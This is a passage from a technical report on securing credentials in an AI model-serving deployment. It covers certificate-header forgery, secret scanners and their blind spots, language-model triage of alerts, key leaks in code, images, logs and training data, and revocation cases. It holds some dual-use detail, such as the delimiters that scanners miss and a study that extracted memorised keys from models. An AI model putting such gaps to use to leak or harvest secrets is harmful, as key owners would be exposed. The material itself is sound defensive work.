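In another common design, the gateway checks the client's certificate and copies it into a header, an extra field in the request it forwards. The program behind the gateway reads the caller's name from that header. But any machine that can connect directly to the program can forge the header, and an outsider can do the same if the gateway lets a forged header through.

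GitHub recommends that every server recheck the signature of the certificate in the header where possible. This helps against a certificate the attacker made but not against a copied one, because the header doesn't prove that the sender holds the private key. Accepting the header only over a mutual TLS connection from the gateway protects better.

Two requests with a false header can test this. The first goes straight to the program from a neighbouring machine and should fail. The second goes from an outside client through the gateway, which should delete or replace the header.

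The remaining error is to follow an address inside a certificate. Certificates can include web or directory addresses where a server can find the issuer's certificate or a list of revoked certificates. If the server connects to any address it finds there, a caller can use a certificate for server-side request forgery. Some programs look up the issuer before they check the signature, so the caller doesn't need a valid certificate.

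Apereo CAS, another login server, had a particularly bad version of this flaw. To check for revoked certificates, it connected to a directory at the address given in the caller's certificate and sent along the password for its own directory. Within a day of the report, the developers fixed the flaw by having CAS stop sending the password to addresses taken from certificates.

A tester can check for this by presenting a certificate that contains an address they control and watching for a connection, which should never come. The example company can turn off these lookups for its internal certificates because they expire within a day. The egress rules on the GPU servers would also block most such connections, but the gateway reads customers' certificates, so it needs its own egress rules.

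These examples show that the mistakes occur in widely used software, but not how common the mistakes are or whether attackers have exploited them.

### When people manage the certificates

A usability study supports the advice to give most customers API keys instead of certificates. *Understanding Student Experiences with TLS Client Authentication* (Shittu, Shubert and colleagues, 2026) followed 46 senior and graduate computer science students who used certificates to log in to a course website for a semester. The course's CA rejected 258 of their 416 certificate requests, or 62%. Of those rejections, 109 occurred because the students' software created 2,048-bit keys by default, while the course required at least 3,072 bits.

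At the end, the students answered six questions about security, such as what to do after losing a private key. Only four students (9%) got all six fully right, and the median student got three. Some of the gaps would matter in a real incident. Only 63% fully understood what to do about a stolen key, and only 22% knew that an owner who loses the certificate but still has the key can simply request a new certificate.

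The students used certificates in web browsers, and many of their difficulties came from confusing browser menus. These results don't apply directly to a service mesh, where software creates and renews the keys. They are more relevant to business customers and to administrators who create certificates by hand, although people who do this regularly would probably do better than the students.

Of the 34 students who described how they stored their private keys, 14 used an ordinary folder and three used private code repositories. When Shittu and colleagues put a dummy key in a private GitHub repository, they immediately received an alert from GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets.

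## Finding secrets in code, images and build artefacts

A private key is one of the easiest secrets to find automatically, because the file starts with a standard line such as "BEGIN PRIVATE KEY". Other secrets in the example deployment are harder to recognise. The storage key has a known format, but vLLM's API key can be any string the operator chooses, and an administrator's password may be an ordinary word. Scanners therefore combine several methods.

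### How a scanner recognises a secret

The most common way to find secrets is to search for known formats with regular expressions, which describe text patterns. An access key ID for Amazon's cloud, for example, usually starts with "AKIA" and continues with 16 capital letters and digits. Very little other text matches this pattern. But each type of key needs its own pattern, and most passwords have no format to describe.

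Patterns can also fail because of the characters around a key. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested three scanners on the same kinds of key with different surrounding characters. Gitleaks, a popular open-source scanner, found keys followed by a quotation mark or a space, but for six of the nine key types it could detect, it missed any key followed by a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. It would therefore miss a key of these types passed directly to a function, even though it would find the same key stored in a variable.

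Mishra's own scanner had a different fault and missed every SendGrid key that ended in a hyphen. SendGrid is an email service whose keys are made from a set of 64 characters, so this affects about one key in 64. Both scanners had passed their developers' tests, which always put the key in the same position.

A second method measures how random a string looks. Shannon entropy, in bits per character, is

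H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, and the sum covers every different character. In "password", the letter s appears twice and six other letters appear once each, so the entropy is 6 × (1/8 × 3) + (1/4 × 2) = 2.75 bits. A random hexadecimal string has only 16 possible digits, so it can reach at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A 40-digit one typically scores about 3.7, because some digits repeat more than others by chance. A scanner that reports everything above 3.5 would ignore "password" and report most such keys.

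The formula ignores the order and meaning of the characters. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which scores about 4.1 bits. That is more than any hexadecimal key can score, so a scanner with a single threshold can't report those keys without also reporting this phrase. Commit IDs, the hexadecimal labels that Git gives to saved versions of code, look exactly like random keys.

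Some issuers make their keys easier to recognise by adding a checksum, a few characters computed from the rest of the key. GitHub's tokens end with a six-character checksum. A scanner can repeat the calculation and reject any string with the wrong ending. A random string would pass less than once in a billion tries. The check needs no network connection, but it can't show whether the key still works. The example company could give its customers' API keys a distinctive prefix and a checksum so scanners can find them.

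A scanner can check whether a key works by using it in a harmless request to the issuer, such as a request for the name of the key's account. TruffleHog, another open-source scanner, does this for many types of key. If the issuer accepts the key, the string is almost certainly a live credential, although its owner may have meant it to be public. This method can't test a database password if a firewall blocks the scanner from reaching the database.

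Learned classifiers, which are trained on labelled examples, can use clues in the surrounding text, such as a comment that describes a key as a placeholder. Most recent designs use a language model for this and run it only on strings that a simpler scanner has already flagged.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's code and build files contain 1,000,000 strings that could be secrets, and 1,000 of them are. A scanner that finds 90% of the secrets (its recall) reports 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 strings, it produces 9,990 false alerts. Its precision, the share of alerts that are genuine, is 900/10,890, or about 8%.

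Asking the issuers helps a great deal, but only for some of the secrets. According to GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, a company that prioritises only confirmed secrets misses 46% of the critical ones because no automatic check can confirm them. If the same proportion applied here, issuers would confirm 486 of the 900:

| Alerts | Number | Genuine | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts before checking | 10,890 | 900 | 8% |
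| Confirmed by an issuer | 486 | 486 | 100% |
| Not confirmed | 10,404 | 414 | 4% |

The company should deal with the 486 first, but if it ignored the rest, its recall would fall from 90% to 49%. The last row is somewhat pessimistic, because issuers would also reject some of the false alerts, and the company could then give those a low priority.

In practice the proportion of false alerts can be even higher. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran TruffleHog on about 840,000 public repositories and got 4.4 million alerts. Two people with security expertise checked a random sample of 2,000, and a third settled their disagreements. Fewer than 3.4% of the alerts were genuine. TruffleHog's patterns for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72% of the alerts, and many of these were commit IDs or default settings. The company could therefore save a lot of work by finding and correcting the two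 or three patterns that cause most of its alerts.

### How the scanners compare

The largest comparison is now rather old. Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 public repositories and compared the results with SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 possible secrets from the same repositories. Two researchers had labelled each of these by hand, and 15,084 were real. These were the results for six of the scanners:

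| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's secret scanner | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| An unnamed commercial product | 25% | 48% |
| GitGuardian's ggshield | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1% | 67% |

Recall here is the share of different secrets that a scanner found at least once in the right repository. The paper's text also gives GitHub's recall as 6%, but its counts (1,606 of 4,457 secrets) match the 36% in the table.

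GitHub's scanner raised 1,721 alerts, while SpectralOps raised about 1.5 million, of which one in 324 was genuine. Checking that many alerts by hand would be impractical, so the extra secrets SpectralOps found would be of little use.

The comparison probably favours Gitleaks. *AssetHarvester* (2024) points out that SecretBench's creators used Gitleaks and TruffleHog to build the collection, so it may lack secrets that both miss. The paper describes a tool that links each password to the database it opens, partly by following how a program uses the value. On 2,114 database secrets, the tool had 92% precision and 90% recall, while the nine general scanners all had less than 50% precision and 41% recall. The tool also found 86 secrets that were missing from SecretBench.

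Mishra tested newer versions of Gitleaks and TruffleHog against a scanner Mishra wrote, using 400 artificial keys of ten types. Mishra's scanner found all ten types, Gitleaks found eight or nine depending on how realistic the keys were, and TruffleHog found six. Each scanner found either every key of a given type or none, so the test amounts to ten observations, not 400. Even the gap between ten types and six could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125), so Mishra sensibly does not rank the scanners.

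The test was also unfair to TruffleHog. TruffleHog reported an Amazon access key only when both of its parts were present, which avoids alerts about half a credential but could miss a key whose parts are in different files. It also had no network access, so it couldn't check the keys with their issuers. On the code of three other open-source projects, Mishra's scanner raised 10 false alarms, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

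A third open-source tool, detect-secrets, is missing from both comparisons. Basak and colleagues left it out because it doesn't report secrets in plain text, which is safer for users but made it impossible to match its results to SecretBench.

| Scanner | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | High recall, including in old versions of code | Many false alarms |
| TruffleHog | Can confirm with the issuer that a key works | Very many false alarms among unconfirmed results |
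| detect-secrets | Keeps a list of known findings and reports only new ones | Doesn't search old versions; little independent evidence of accuracy |
| GitHub's scanner | Few false alarms, and can block an upload | Misses many secrets without a recognisable format |

There is a good case for using two scanners. In a comparison of the three scanners with the highest recall, Gitleaks found 632 secrets that the other two missed, and TruffleHog found 334. The example company could run both on its code, check the keys with their issuers where possible, and review the unconfirmed results separately.

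### Language models as a second check

*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could tell real secrets from harmless strings, given each candidate and about 200 characters of surrounding code. GPT-4o, with a few examples in its prompt, had 93% precision and 95% recall. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did better after training on SecretBench, with 4 false alarms and 37 missed secrets on a test set of 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings.

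Half the strings in that test were secrets, so precision would be lower on ordinary code. If the Llama model checked all 1,000,000 strings in the earlier example, those error rates would give about 975 true alerts and 2,664 false ones, a precision of 27%. This would take more than two days at 0.19 seconds a string on one GPU. If it checked only the 10,890 alerts from the first scanner, it would keep about 878 of the 900 secrets and 27 of the false alerts, a precision of 97%, in about 35 minutes.

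These error rates are probably too low. The 15,084 real entries in SecretBench contain only 4,457 different secrets, because many secrets appear in several files or versions. Rahman and colleagues divided 15,000 of those entries between training, validation and testing, so the model had probably seen many of the test secrets during training. It might do noticeably worse on a company's own code.

Wang and colleagues' system, Argus, uses several language-model agents to examine an alert in stages. They first check whether the string is a placeholder or has the wrong format, then read the surrounding text, and finally look for other files that use the key. On 97 cases, Argus had 96% precision and 95% recall, at a total cost of $2.21. At that rate, checking the 10,890 alerts would cost about $250.

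The 95% recall corresponds to 53 of 56 secrets, and with so few cases the true figure could be between about 85% and 98%. All the cases came from TruffleHog's alerts, so the recall figure is the share of TruffleHog's genuine finds that Argus kept, not the share of all secrets.

An earlier approach, described by Biringa and Kul (2025) in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, used smaller models. They turned strings into lists of numbers with BERT or GPT-2, two older language models that fit easily on a build server, and trained a classifier on those numbers. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 13% better than the previous best on a public benchmark. However, the classifier they describe sorts credentials into eight types and has no category for harmless strings, so it is unclear how well it would filter out false alarms.

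Some disagreement is unavoidable because people and models apply different definitions of a secret. Several of the Llama model's 37 "misses" were public keys that SecretBench labels as sensitive. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials in live web applications, one company's language model flagged 247 secrets, and another company's model also classified 207 of them as secrets. A company that uses a model to find secrets should write down what counts as one, including whether test keys do.

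### Where to scan

A secret can be in several places at once, and each scan covers only some of them.

| Place | What a scan there can catch that others miss | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | Keys in local files that never reach the repository | Machines where nobody installed the scanner |
| Push protection | Keys from any machine, before the server stores them | Most passwords and unfamiliar key formats |
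| Build pipeline | Less certain matches, and keys in files that a job creates | Nothing stops the key from reaching the repository first |
| Full repository history | Keys that someone has since deleted | Anything that was never in the repository |
| Image layers | Files that a build step or a base image added | Keys that the container receives only when it starts |
| Job logs | Keys that a program printed | Keys that a program printed in an altered form |

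Developers usually check for secrets on their own machines with a pre-commit hook, a small program that Git runs before it saves a new version. This is the best time to find a key, because nobody else has seen it and the developer can just remove it. But a developer can skip the hook with one command-line option. The hook also normally checks only the files about to enter the repository, so the company needs a separate scan for settings files elsewhere on the disk.

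### Push protection and overrides

Push protection works on the code-hosting company's servers, so it doesn't depend on each developer's set-up. GitHub scans the uploaded code while the developer waits and rejects the upload if it finds a secret. The scan has to be fast, and InfoQ (2023) reports that GitHub uses Intel's Hyperscan, a library for matching many patterns at once. False alarms have to be rare because each one interrupts the developer's work. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* explains that push protection applies stricter criteria than GitHub's ordinary scanning, which only raises an alert afterwards.

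GitHub started push protection with 69 patterns. By early 2024 its secret scanning covered over 200 types of token from more than 180 providers, according to GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories*. Push protection is free for public repositories, but a company needs a paid licence to use it on private code, like the code in the example.

A developer can override the block by saying that the key is for tests, that the alert is a false positive, or that they will fix it later. The last reason leaves an open alert, but the key still enters the repository. GitHub also records the override in the audit log and emails the owners. An organisation can use a setting called delegated bypass to require a reviewer's approval for each override. The example company should turn this on, because a developer in a hurry may misjudge whether removing a key can wait.

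The evidence that push protection reduces leaks is limited. GitHub (2023) credits it with preventing 17,000 potential leaks in its first 13 months or so and saving over 95,000 hours of work, or about 5.6 hours per leak. Some of the blocked secrets may already have expired, and other scanners might have caught some of the rest. Comparing similar projects with and without push protection would be a better test, but no such study appears to be public.

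GitHub also does not seem to publish how often developers override the block. An organisation can calculate its own rate from the counts of blocked and overridden secrets in GitHub's customer statistics (GitHub, 2024). If the example company had 40 blocks in a year and 10 overrides, its rate would be 25%. It should then check whether those ten keys worked, because ten false alarms would mean a pattern needs correcting, while ten live keys would mean developers are ignoring the warnings.

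Scanners are likely to miss keys for new AI providers, because they can't recognise a new format until someone adds a pattern for it. GitGuardian, which competes with GitHub's scanner, reports that leaked AI keys are more likely than others to get past existing protections. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) rightly treats GitGuardian's figures as a vendor's measurements, separate from peer-reviewed research. The claim is plausible, though, and easy to test. The company can create a key with each provider it uses, revoke it, and push it to an empty test repository. It can then write its own patterns for any keys that GitHub doesn't block.

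### Pipelines, history, images and logs

The pipeline can run slower and more sensitive scans because no developer is waiting at the keyboard. It can also stop a deployment when it finds a key. By then the key is already in the repository's history, so removing it from the latest version is not enough.

The company also has to scan the repository's history, because a scan of the current files misses a key that someone deleted last year. Private repositories need this scan too. GitGuardian found secrets about six times as often in internal repositories as in public ones, perhaps because developers are less careful with code they don't expect strangers to see.

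Wiz, which sells cloud security, ran an unusually broad search for secrets leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. According to SecurityWeek, it examined full repository histories, deleted copies of repositories, job logs and the personal repositories of people connected with each company. Of the companies with a presence on GitHub, 65% had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify.

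One company that leaked secrets had no public repositories and only 14 members, while another had 60 public repositories and no leaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks*. A company therefore can't rely on keeping its own repositories private to prevent leaks. The 65% figure includes any company with even one minor leak, so it doesn't show how many were in serious danger.

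Container images also keep a history, because each layer of an image stores the changes from one build step. If one step copies in a settings file and a later step deletes it, the file disappears from the running container but remains in the earlier layer, so a scanner has to unpack every layer to find it. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023) cites an earlier search that found secrets in 46,076 of 6.3 million public images. That search covered only the build instructions, so it would have missed keys inside copied files.

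A secret in a base image spreads to every image built on it. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image of an official application from Replicate, a model-hosting company, contained one of the Replicate team's access tokens. The same token appeared in the images of 76 other applications. Their developers had not written the token into their own code, so scanning their repositories would not have found it.

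Logs can leak keys even when developers store them correctly. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 applications that kept secrets in the platform's protected storage but might have printed them to a log. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests about 176 among all 936. Many of the false alarms were programs that printed only the first few characters of a key or printed the key only after an error.

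Build systems usually replace known secrets in job logs with asterisks. This can fail if a program encodes a secret before printing it, so the company should scan the logs too. It should also keep keys out of web addresses, because uvicorn, the web server vLLM uses, logs the address of each request by default, including any key in it.

### Notebooks and model repositories

A notebook file stores a program's output alongside its code. If a researcher prints the machine's settings while debugging, any keys among them stay in the file, even if the code never contained them. Clearing the output before saving prevents this. The file format also puts a backslash before each double quotation mark in the code, so a search pattern that requires a quotation mark right after a key may miss the key. Wang and colleagues' test included only three notebook files, far too few to compare the scanners. Argus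 and Gitleaks handled all three correctly, and TruffleHog handled two.

Model repositories hold settings, scripts and notebooks alongside the weights. The company can exclude the 600 GB of weights from entropy checks, because compressed numbers look random and would cause many false alarms. It should still scan the smaller files.

Early evidence of leaks in this area came from Lasso Security, which sells AI security products. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* reports that Lasso found 1,681 exposed Hugging Face tokens in code repositories in 2023. The tokens gave access to repositories at 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

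Gu and colleagues later examined 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, a Chinese model platform. They found 3,418 different tokens and keys written directly into 4,846 of the applications, or about 0.5%. Private keys were the most common type, with 662 found. Most were on Hugging Face, even though it scans repositories with TruffleHog.

Gu and colleagues take this as a sign of serious gaps in Hugging Face's scanning. They may be partly right, but their total counts every key that a scanner recognised, whether or not it still worked. If Hugging Face acts mainly on keys confirmed to work, some of the difference would be expired or inactive keys.

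### Training data

Secrets on public web pages can also end up in the text that models learn from. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan of the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use. Leon, who works for Truffle Security, the maker of TruffleHog, counted only keys that their issuers accepted. The scan found 11,908 such keys across 2.76 million of the archive's 2.67 billion pages, and one of them appeared 57,029 times.

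The article's full title places the keys in DeepSeek's training data. That overstates the evidence, because Leon scanned only the public archive, and DeepSeek may have filtered the pages before using them. Leon also suggests that such pages teach models to recommend writing keys into code. This is plausible, but counting keys can't establish it. The count itself is good evidence, because an accepted key is unlikely to be a false alarm.

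Models can memorise some of these keys. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026), researchers used a code prompt to obtain provider keys from Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They also found each key on GitHub, so the models had not invented strings in the right format, but an attacker could have found the keys there without a model. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test whether the keys worked.

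The risk is greater for a company that trains a model on private code or support messages, because a customer might then obtain a key that was never public. If the example company trains its model further on internal data, it should scan that data for secrets first, because removing a key from a trained model may mean repeating the training.

### Tool settings and saved conversations

Developers increasingly connect language models to databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to tools. The settings file for such a tool often contains the service's password or key. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP settings files. Among those that still worked, Google API keys and database logins were the most common. GitGuardian partly blames instructions that tell users to put keys directly in the file.

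Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* supports that explanation, reporting that about 48% of the MCP servers it reviewed recommended insecure storage. Trend Micro sells security products too, and "insecure" could include a file that only its owner can read, which is a modest risk on a single-user laptop. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes how the risk grows when other users of a shared machine can read the file or when backup software copies it to cloud storage.

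Saved conversations with AI agents need scanning for the same reason. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) examined 230,935 stored sessions from a security agent and found that users sometimes pasted a whole settings file, including keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, and asked the agent to continue a failed job. The agent then used those keys in its next step. A pre-commit hook would not catch these keys because they reach the conversation without entering a repository. The company can scan the folders where its developers' agents save sessions and set the agents to delete old ones automatically.

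## Revoking leaked keys and replacing long-lived ones

A leaked key keeps working until somebody revokes it at the service that issued it. Strangers often find keys on GitHub within minutes, but most owners take months to revoke them, if they ever do. Companies can respond faster if they prepare, and can avoid much of the problem by using credentials that expire on their own.

### Five steps after an alert

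Suppose a developer at the example company pushes the storage key to a public repository by mistake. The company should then:

1. Confirm that the string is a key, and find out what it opens and whether it works.
2. Revoke it at the service that issued it.
3. Issue a replacement with narrower permissions, and install it everywhere that needs one.
4. Search the usage logs for anything a stranger did with the old key.
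5. Clean the repository's history.

Many alerts need only the first step. When GitHub worked through more than 20,000 alerts about its own code, five repositories accounted for roughly 18,000 of them, and every secret in that group was inactive. If nobody can tell within a few minutes whether a key works, the company should assume it does.

Advice differs on whether to revoke the old key before creating a new one. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* recommends revoking first, while the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, recommends creating the new key first. Revoking first is safer after a public leak, but a short delay to prevent an outage is reasonable if only five employees could read the key. The example company can revoke its storage key immediately, because the GPU servers need it only at start-up and would keep answering prompts without it. Amazon's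 cloud also lets an administrator deactivate a key without deleting it, and reactivate it if something important breaks.

An intruder may already have exchanged the leaked key for temporary tokens. Google Cloud warns that its usual commands can't cancel a service account's access tokens, so responders have to deal with those tokens as well as the key file.

The replacement key has to reach every copy of the system at once. *Secrets That Survive Everything* points out that a build that inserts a key into the software gives the test copies the same key as the public copy. Somebody must also remove the key from the build, or the next build may publish the replacement.

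The log search should start from the day of the leak, which may be months before the alert. It should include any new users and keys, because an intruder who created one can use it to return after the company revokes the leaked key. Amazon's audit log doesn't record reads of individual files in object storage unless the owner turns on that feature. The example company should turn it on now, or it won't be able to tell whether somebody downloaded the weights.

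### The CISA leak

CISA had to follow most of these steps in May 2026. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that a contractor had kept a public repository with administrator credentials for three of the agency's Amazon accounts. The repository dated from November 2025, and the contractor had turned off GitHub's push protection.

CISA took the repository offline, saved a copy for its investigators, and eventually replaced every credential in the environments that the contractor administered. But the Amazon keys worked for 48 hours after the repository went offline. More seriously, Ayrey reports in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* that a key that could change the settings of every repository in a CISA organisation on GitHub still worked two days after the news story. Scanners labelled it only as a private key, and an investigator had to combine it with a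 number from another file to find out what it controlled.

Ayrey, writing for Truffle Security, counts more than ten separate replacement procedures involving at least six vendors. CISA admits that it had no plan ready for this kind of leak and that replacing the keys took longer than it expected.

CISA also reports that, according to its logs, nobody used the leaked credentials outside its own environments. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, because a consultant had tested the Amazon keys and Truffle Security had logged in to GitHub with the other key. CISA may have meant that nobody misused the credentials.

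### Why deleting the key does nothing

A key deleted from a repository stays in its history. Other people may have cloned the repository (copied it to their own machines) or forked it (made a linked copy on GitHub). Public archives also record GitHub activity, and Truffle Security used them to reconstruct CISA's repository after its removal.

Truffle Security found more than 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site, in late 2025 and reported them to their owners and issuers. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. It then looked at what the developers had done:

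| What the developer did | Share | Where the secret remained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.7% | The current code |
| Replaced it in a new version of the file | 33% | The repository's history |
| Removed it, then added a secret again | 5.9% | The current code |
| Deleted or hid the repository | 2.3% | Copies that scanners had already made |
| Rewrote the history | 0.9% | Old versions that the site still served to anyone with their ID |

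The shares add up to more than 100%, so some categories must overlap. At least some of the shares cover only repositories whose secrets still worked, which leaves out developers who revoked theirs. The table is therefore useful as a list of failed fixes, but it doesn't reliably show how often developers choose them.

Cleaning the history still has some value because it reduces repeated alerts and hides the key from casual readers, but it can wait until the key no longer works.

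### How soon strangers use a leaked key

Several researchers have planted Amazon keys in public code and recorded how soon they were first used. In the largest of these tests, *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put a working key in each of 75 private repositories and made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. The first use came after six minutes, and most of the keys that attracted a visitor first did so at around eight minutes. No outsider reached the repositories that were public for only a minute.

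| Test | Site | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparitech, 2020 | GitHub | Use within 1 minute |
| Codatus, 2026 | GitHub | First use after 6 minutes |
| Truffle Security, 2026 | GitHub | 43 uses in the first hour |
| Truffle Security, 2026 | GitLab | 2 uses in the first hour |
| Truffle Security, 2026 | Bitbucket | No use in 48 hours |

GitHub is easy to watch because it publishes a live feed of new activity. Truffle Security planted keys in only three repositories across the three sites, so its comparison is weak evidence about GitLab and Bitbucket.

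Outsiders used Codatus's keys 139 times, and 134 of those requests only checked whether the key worked. The other five, all from one machine, listed servers and databases in the account. The SANS Internet Storm Center traced nearly all the tests of its own planted keys to a single company. Some of the people testing keys may be researchers who want to warn the owner, but anyone who has checked a key can still use or sell it later. Thirty-eight of the 139 uses came after Codatus had hidden the repository again.

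In Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, the first attacker had listed the account's machines, users and permissions within four minutes of the leak. If the example company's storage accepted connections from anywhere, a thief who found the storage key six minutes after a leak could copy the 600 GB of weights in another eight minutes at 10 Gbit/s.

### How long owners take to revoke it

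Owners are far slower:

| Keys | Still working |
|---|---|
| 10,000 on GitHub, autumn 2023 | 74% after 31 days |
| 1,175 on websites, after researchers notified the owners | 74% after 14 days, 56% after 172 days |
| More than 22,000 on GitLab and Bitbucket, after notification | 80.9% after six months |
| Secrets on GitHub that worked in 2022 | 64% in January 2026 |

The first row comes from Leon, in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*. The study lasted 31 days, which is too short to show that keys are never revoked, but Leon also found that owners who revoked a key mostly did so within three days. GitGuardian, the source of the last row, found a similar pattern over a longer period. Of the working secrets that leaked in 2025, 77% were still valid when GitGuardian retested them, compared with 64% of those from 2022, so very few owners seem to act after the first year.

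GitGuardian also cites a much lower figure from Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes a yearly report on breaches. Verizon put the median time to fix a secret leaked on GitHub at 94 days. That figure is based on 141 cases and probably includes only leaks that somebody fixed.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, show that people often remove leaked keys without revoking them. They found 1,748 working keys in the public pages of about 9,800 websites, where a key had typically been visible for a year. Within two weeks of their writing to the owners, the number of keys still on the websites fell by half, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. By day 172, some of the removed keys had returned to the pages. Demir and colleagues think the owners republished them by accident, which could easily happen if the build still contained the key.

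More than half of the researchers' emails bounced. In the CISA case, the person who found the leak tried the contractor and a form for reporting software flaws before going to a journalist. The example company should publish a security contact and make sure someone reads the messages.

### GitGuardian's count for 2025

GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, the largest regular count of leaked secrets, reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells secret scanning and benefits from alarming totals, but it also reports that public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

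The 34% increase also depends on a revised total for 2024. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) gave 23.77 million for that year, which would make the increase 21%. GitGuardian later applied a better filter for false alarms to its older data, lowering the 2024 total to about 21 million. The 34% figure is the right comparison because it uses the same filter for both years.

Secrets for AI services rose by 81% to 1,275,105, or about 4% of the total. Better detection could explain part of the rise, because GitGuardian added many patterns for AI services during 2025 and may not have searched the older data with them.

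The same report found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones, a nearly sixfold gap. Carelessness is probably not the only cause, because public GitHub also contains huge numbers of tiny student projects with nothing to leak. According to the full report, 28% of the incidents inside companies involved secrets that appeared only in chats, tickets and similar tools, so anyone replacing a key should search those places too.

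GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against a baseline of 1.5% for all public commits. This yearly average is higher than any monthly figure in GitGuardian's full report, so GitGuardian must have counted differently or made a mistake. The monthly rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%) in August and fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, about the same as for people working without the tool, so the yearly figure is a poor guide to current versions.

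### When the provider revokes the key

The service that issued a key can revoke it without waiting for the owner. GitHub sends keys it finds in public repositories to the companies that issued them, and it now counts hundreds of issuers in this programme. OpenAI disables its leaked keys automatically, and GitHub (2021) reported that the whole process took a few seconds. Anthropic also revokes its leaked keys and tells the users, according to GitHub (2024). Google Cloud has disabled leaked service account keys by default since June 2024, although customers can have Google wait for signs of abuse first.

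Amazon responds to a leaked key by attaching a quarantine policy that blocks some dangerous actions, but it doesn't revoke the key. In ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, a test on GitLab, the policy arrived 22 seconds after the key became public, but only once the author had set up GitLab's secret detection. In Codatus's test on GitHub, it took between 4.5 and 9 hours. GitHub may need longer to search a whole repository that has just become public than to check one new commit. The owner still has to revoke the key, and the quarantine may not stop someone from reading the weights.

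Automatic revocation seems to work. Truffle Security found that Amazon keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket. GitGuardian and Google found a similar pattern with leaked private keys for website certificates. They sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations and got replies from fewer than 10%, but once they told the certificate authorities, the authorities revoked every affected certificate.

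This protection mostly covers keys with a recognisable format in public code. It won't help if the example company leaks a key in a private repository, an image or a job log. The company can automate some detection and revocation itself. In a demonstration by Truffle Security, a pipeline job found a GitHub token and revoked it 12 seconds after the upload. Automatic revocation may suddenly stop a program from working, so it makes sense to start with keys whose loss would not interrupt the service.

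### How a job gets a credential that expires

A pipeline doesn't need a permanent cloud key. With OpenID Connect, a standard for signed statements of identity, a job can prove where it is running and receive a temporary credential. For a GitHub job that uploads an image to a registry on Amazon's cloud, it works like this:

1. An administrator sets up the cloud account once to accept GitHub's signatures. The administrator also creates a role, a set of permissions that a program can borrow, which here allows only uploads to one image repository.
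2. When the job runs, it requests an identity statement from GitHub. The job's settings must permit this.
3. GitHub signs a statement that names the repository, the branch and the intended recipient. It expires within minutes.
4. The job sends the statement to Amazon's token service and asks for the role.
5. Amazon checks the signature, the expiry time and the recipient, and compares the repository and branch with the role's trust rule.
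6. If everything matches, Amazon returns a temporary credential. It lasts an hour by default, and the job can request as little as 15 minutes.

The company stores no cloud key at GitHub, so none can leak from a settings file or an old commit. The temporary credential can still leak, for example in a job log, and a copy works on any machine until it expires, even if the job finishes sooner. With a 15-minute lifetime, a credential that leaks ten minutes after it is created has five minutes left, less than the shortest delay in Codatus's test. A short lifetime doesn't stop malicious code inside the job, which can use the credential immediately.

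### A trust rule that is too broad

The trust rule determines which jobs can borrow the role, and one misplaced asterisk can admit far too many. GitHub puts the repository and branch in a field called the subject. If the company's GitHub name is "example-co" and its code is in a repository called "serving", these rules have very different effects:

| Rule for the subject | Who can get the credential |
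|---|---|
| `repo:example-co*` | The company, and any stranger who registers a name such as "example-co-2" |
| `repo:example-co/*` | Any job in any of the company's repositories |
| `repo:example-co/serving:*` | Any job in the serving repository, on any branch |
| `repo:example-co/serving:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch of the serving repository |

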